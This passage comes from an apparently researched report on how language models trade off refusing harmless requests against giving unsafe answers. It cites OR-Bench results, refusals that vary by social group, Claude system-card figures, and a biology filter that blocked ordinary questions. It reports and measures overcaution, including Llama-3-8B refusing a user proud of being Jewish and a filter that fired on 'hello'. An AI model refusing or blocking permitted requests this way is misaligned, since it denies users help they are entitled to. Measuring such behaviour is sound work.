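Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 models with downloadable weights on these and two other collections, which gave over 7 million answers. Two of the 21 models then judged whether each answer was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. On OR-Bench, five of the models had these results:

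| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to give fewer unsafe answers. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was practically zero (−0.03). Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. Reducing needless refusals therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, although engineers may still face a trade-off when they adjust any one model.

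The harmful-answer column is less certain than the refusal column because Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed closely on needless refusals but differed considerably on which answers were harmful. The models are also small or fairly old.

The refusals were uneven, like the word list's removals from C4. In a set of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The filter made the chatbot less useful for talking about a group it was meant to protect. Protection also varied by group. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9 percent of hostile prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group.

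#### Whether refusals have fallen

In the Llama family, needless refusals on the same collection rose from 6.6 percent for Llama-2-7B to 8.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12 percent. Training open models to reason before they answer hasn't removed the trade-off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier safety methods for such models. SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave little protection against harmful requests, while R2D protected well but often refused many more harmless requests. The paper's own method still refuses some harmless requests.

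Anthropic's models have much lower refusal rates on the company's own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded safely to 98.76 percent of harmful requests, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review on LessWrong, gives 99.78 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 also refused more harmless requests, 0.23 percent compared with 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, refused 0.04 percent of harmless requests that came with plenty of context, which may be an easier test.

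In 2026 the trade-off seems to have moved the other way. In July, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models and still responded safely to harmful requests at a high rate. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that needless refusals were rare but that the model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests "somewhat more often" than other recent Claude models. Three weeks later, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported few needless refusals, but slightly fewer safe responses than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances.

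Refusals have fallen to a low level in this family of models, apparently without an increase in harmful answers for Opus 5. The two September models were slightly less safe. None of these rates can show that harmful answers are rarer than a test could detect, so researchers try to estimate how often very rare outputs occur in other ways.

#### Blocks outside the model

The refusal rates also leave out some requests that users can't get answered. Anthropic ran its standard refusal tests on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than the public version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the same model with extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, so the rates don't count a biologist's question that triggers one of those filters.

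Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed one of these blocks. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. When the filter blocks a question, a less capable model answers it, so the user gets a worse reply rather than none. The company knowingly blocked many harmless questions by including a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign, which is what the expected-cost rule recommends when a single miss could be catastrophic.

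The filter sometimes fired on messages that weren't about biology. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes a scientist's bug report that the filter switched models in a session where he had typed only "hello". That is one user's account, but he was one of many who complained.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the new filter passed about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. People could again ask about symptoms or lab results, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. The company verified that the new filter would still "generally" trigger on dangerous requests, but it didn't publish how many of them the filter misses, so outsiders can't tell how much risk the narrower block added.
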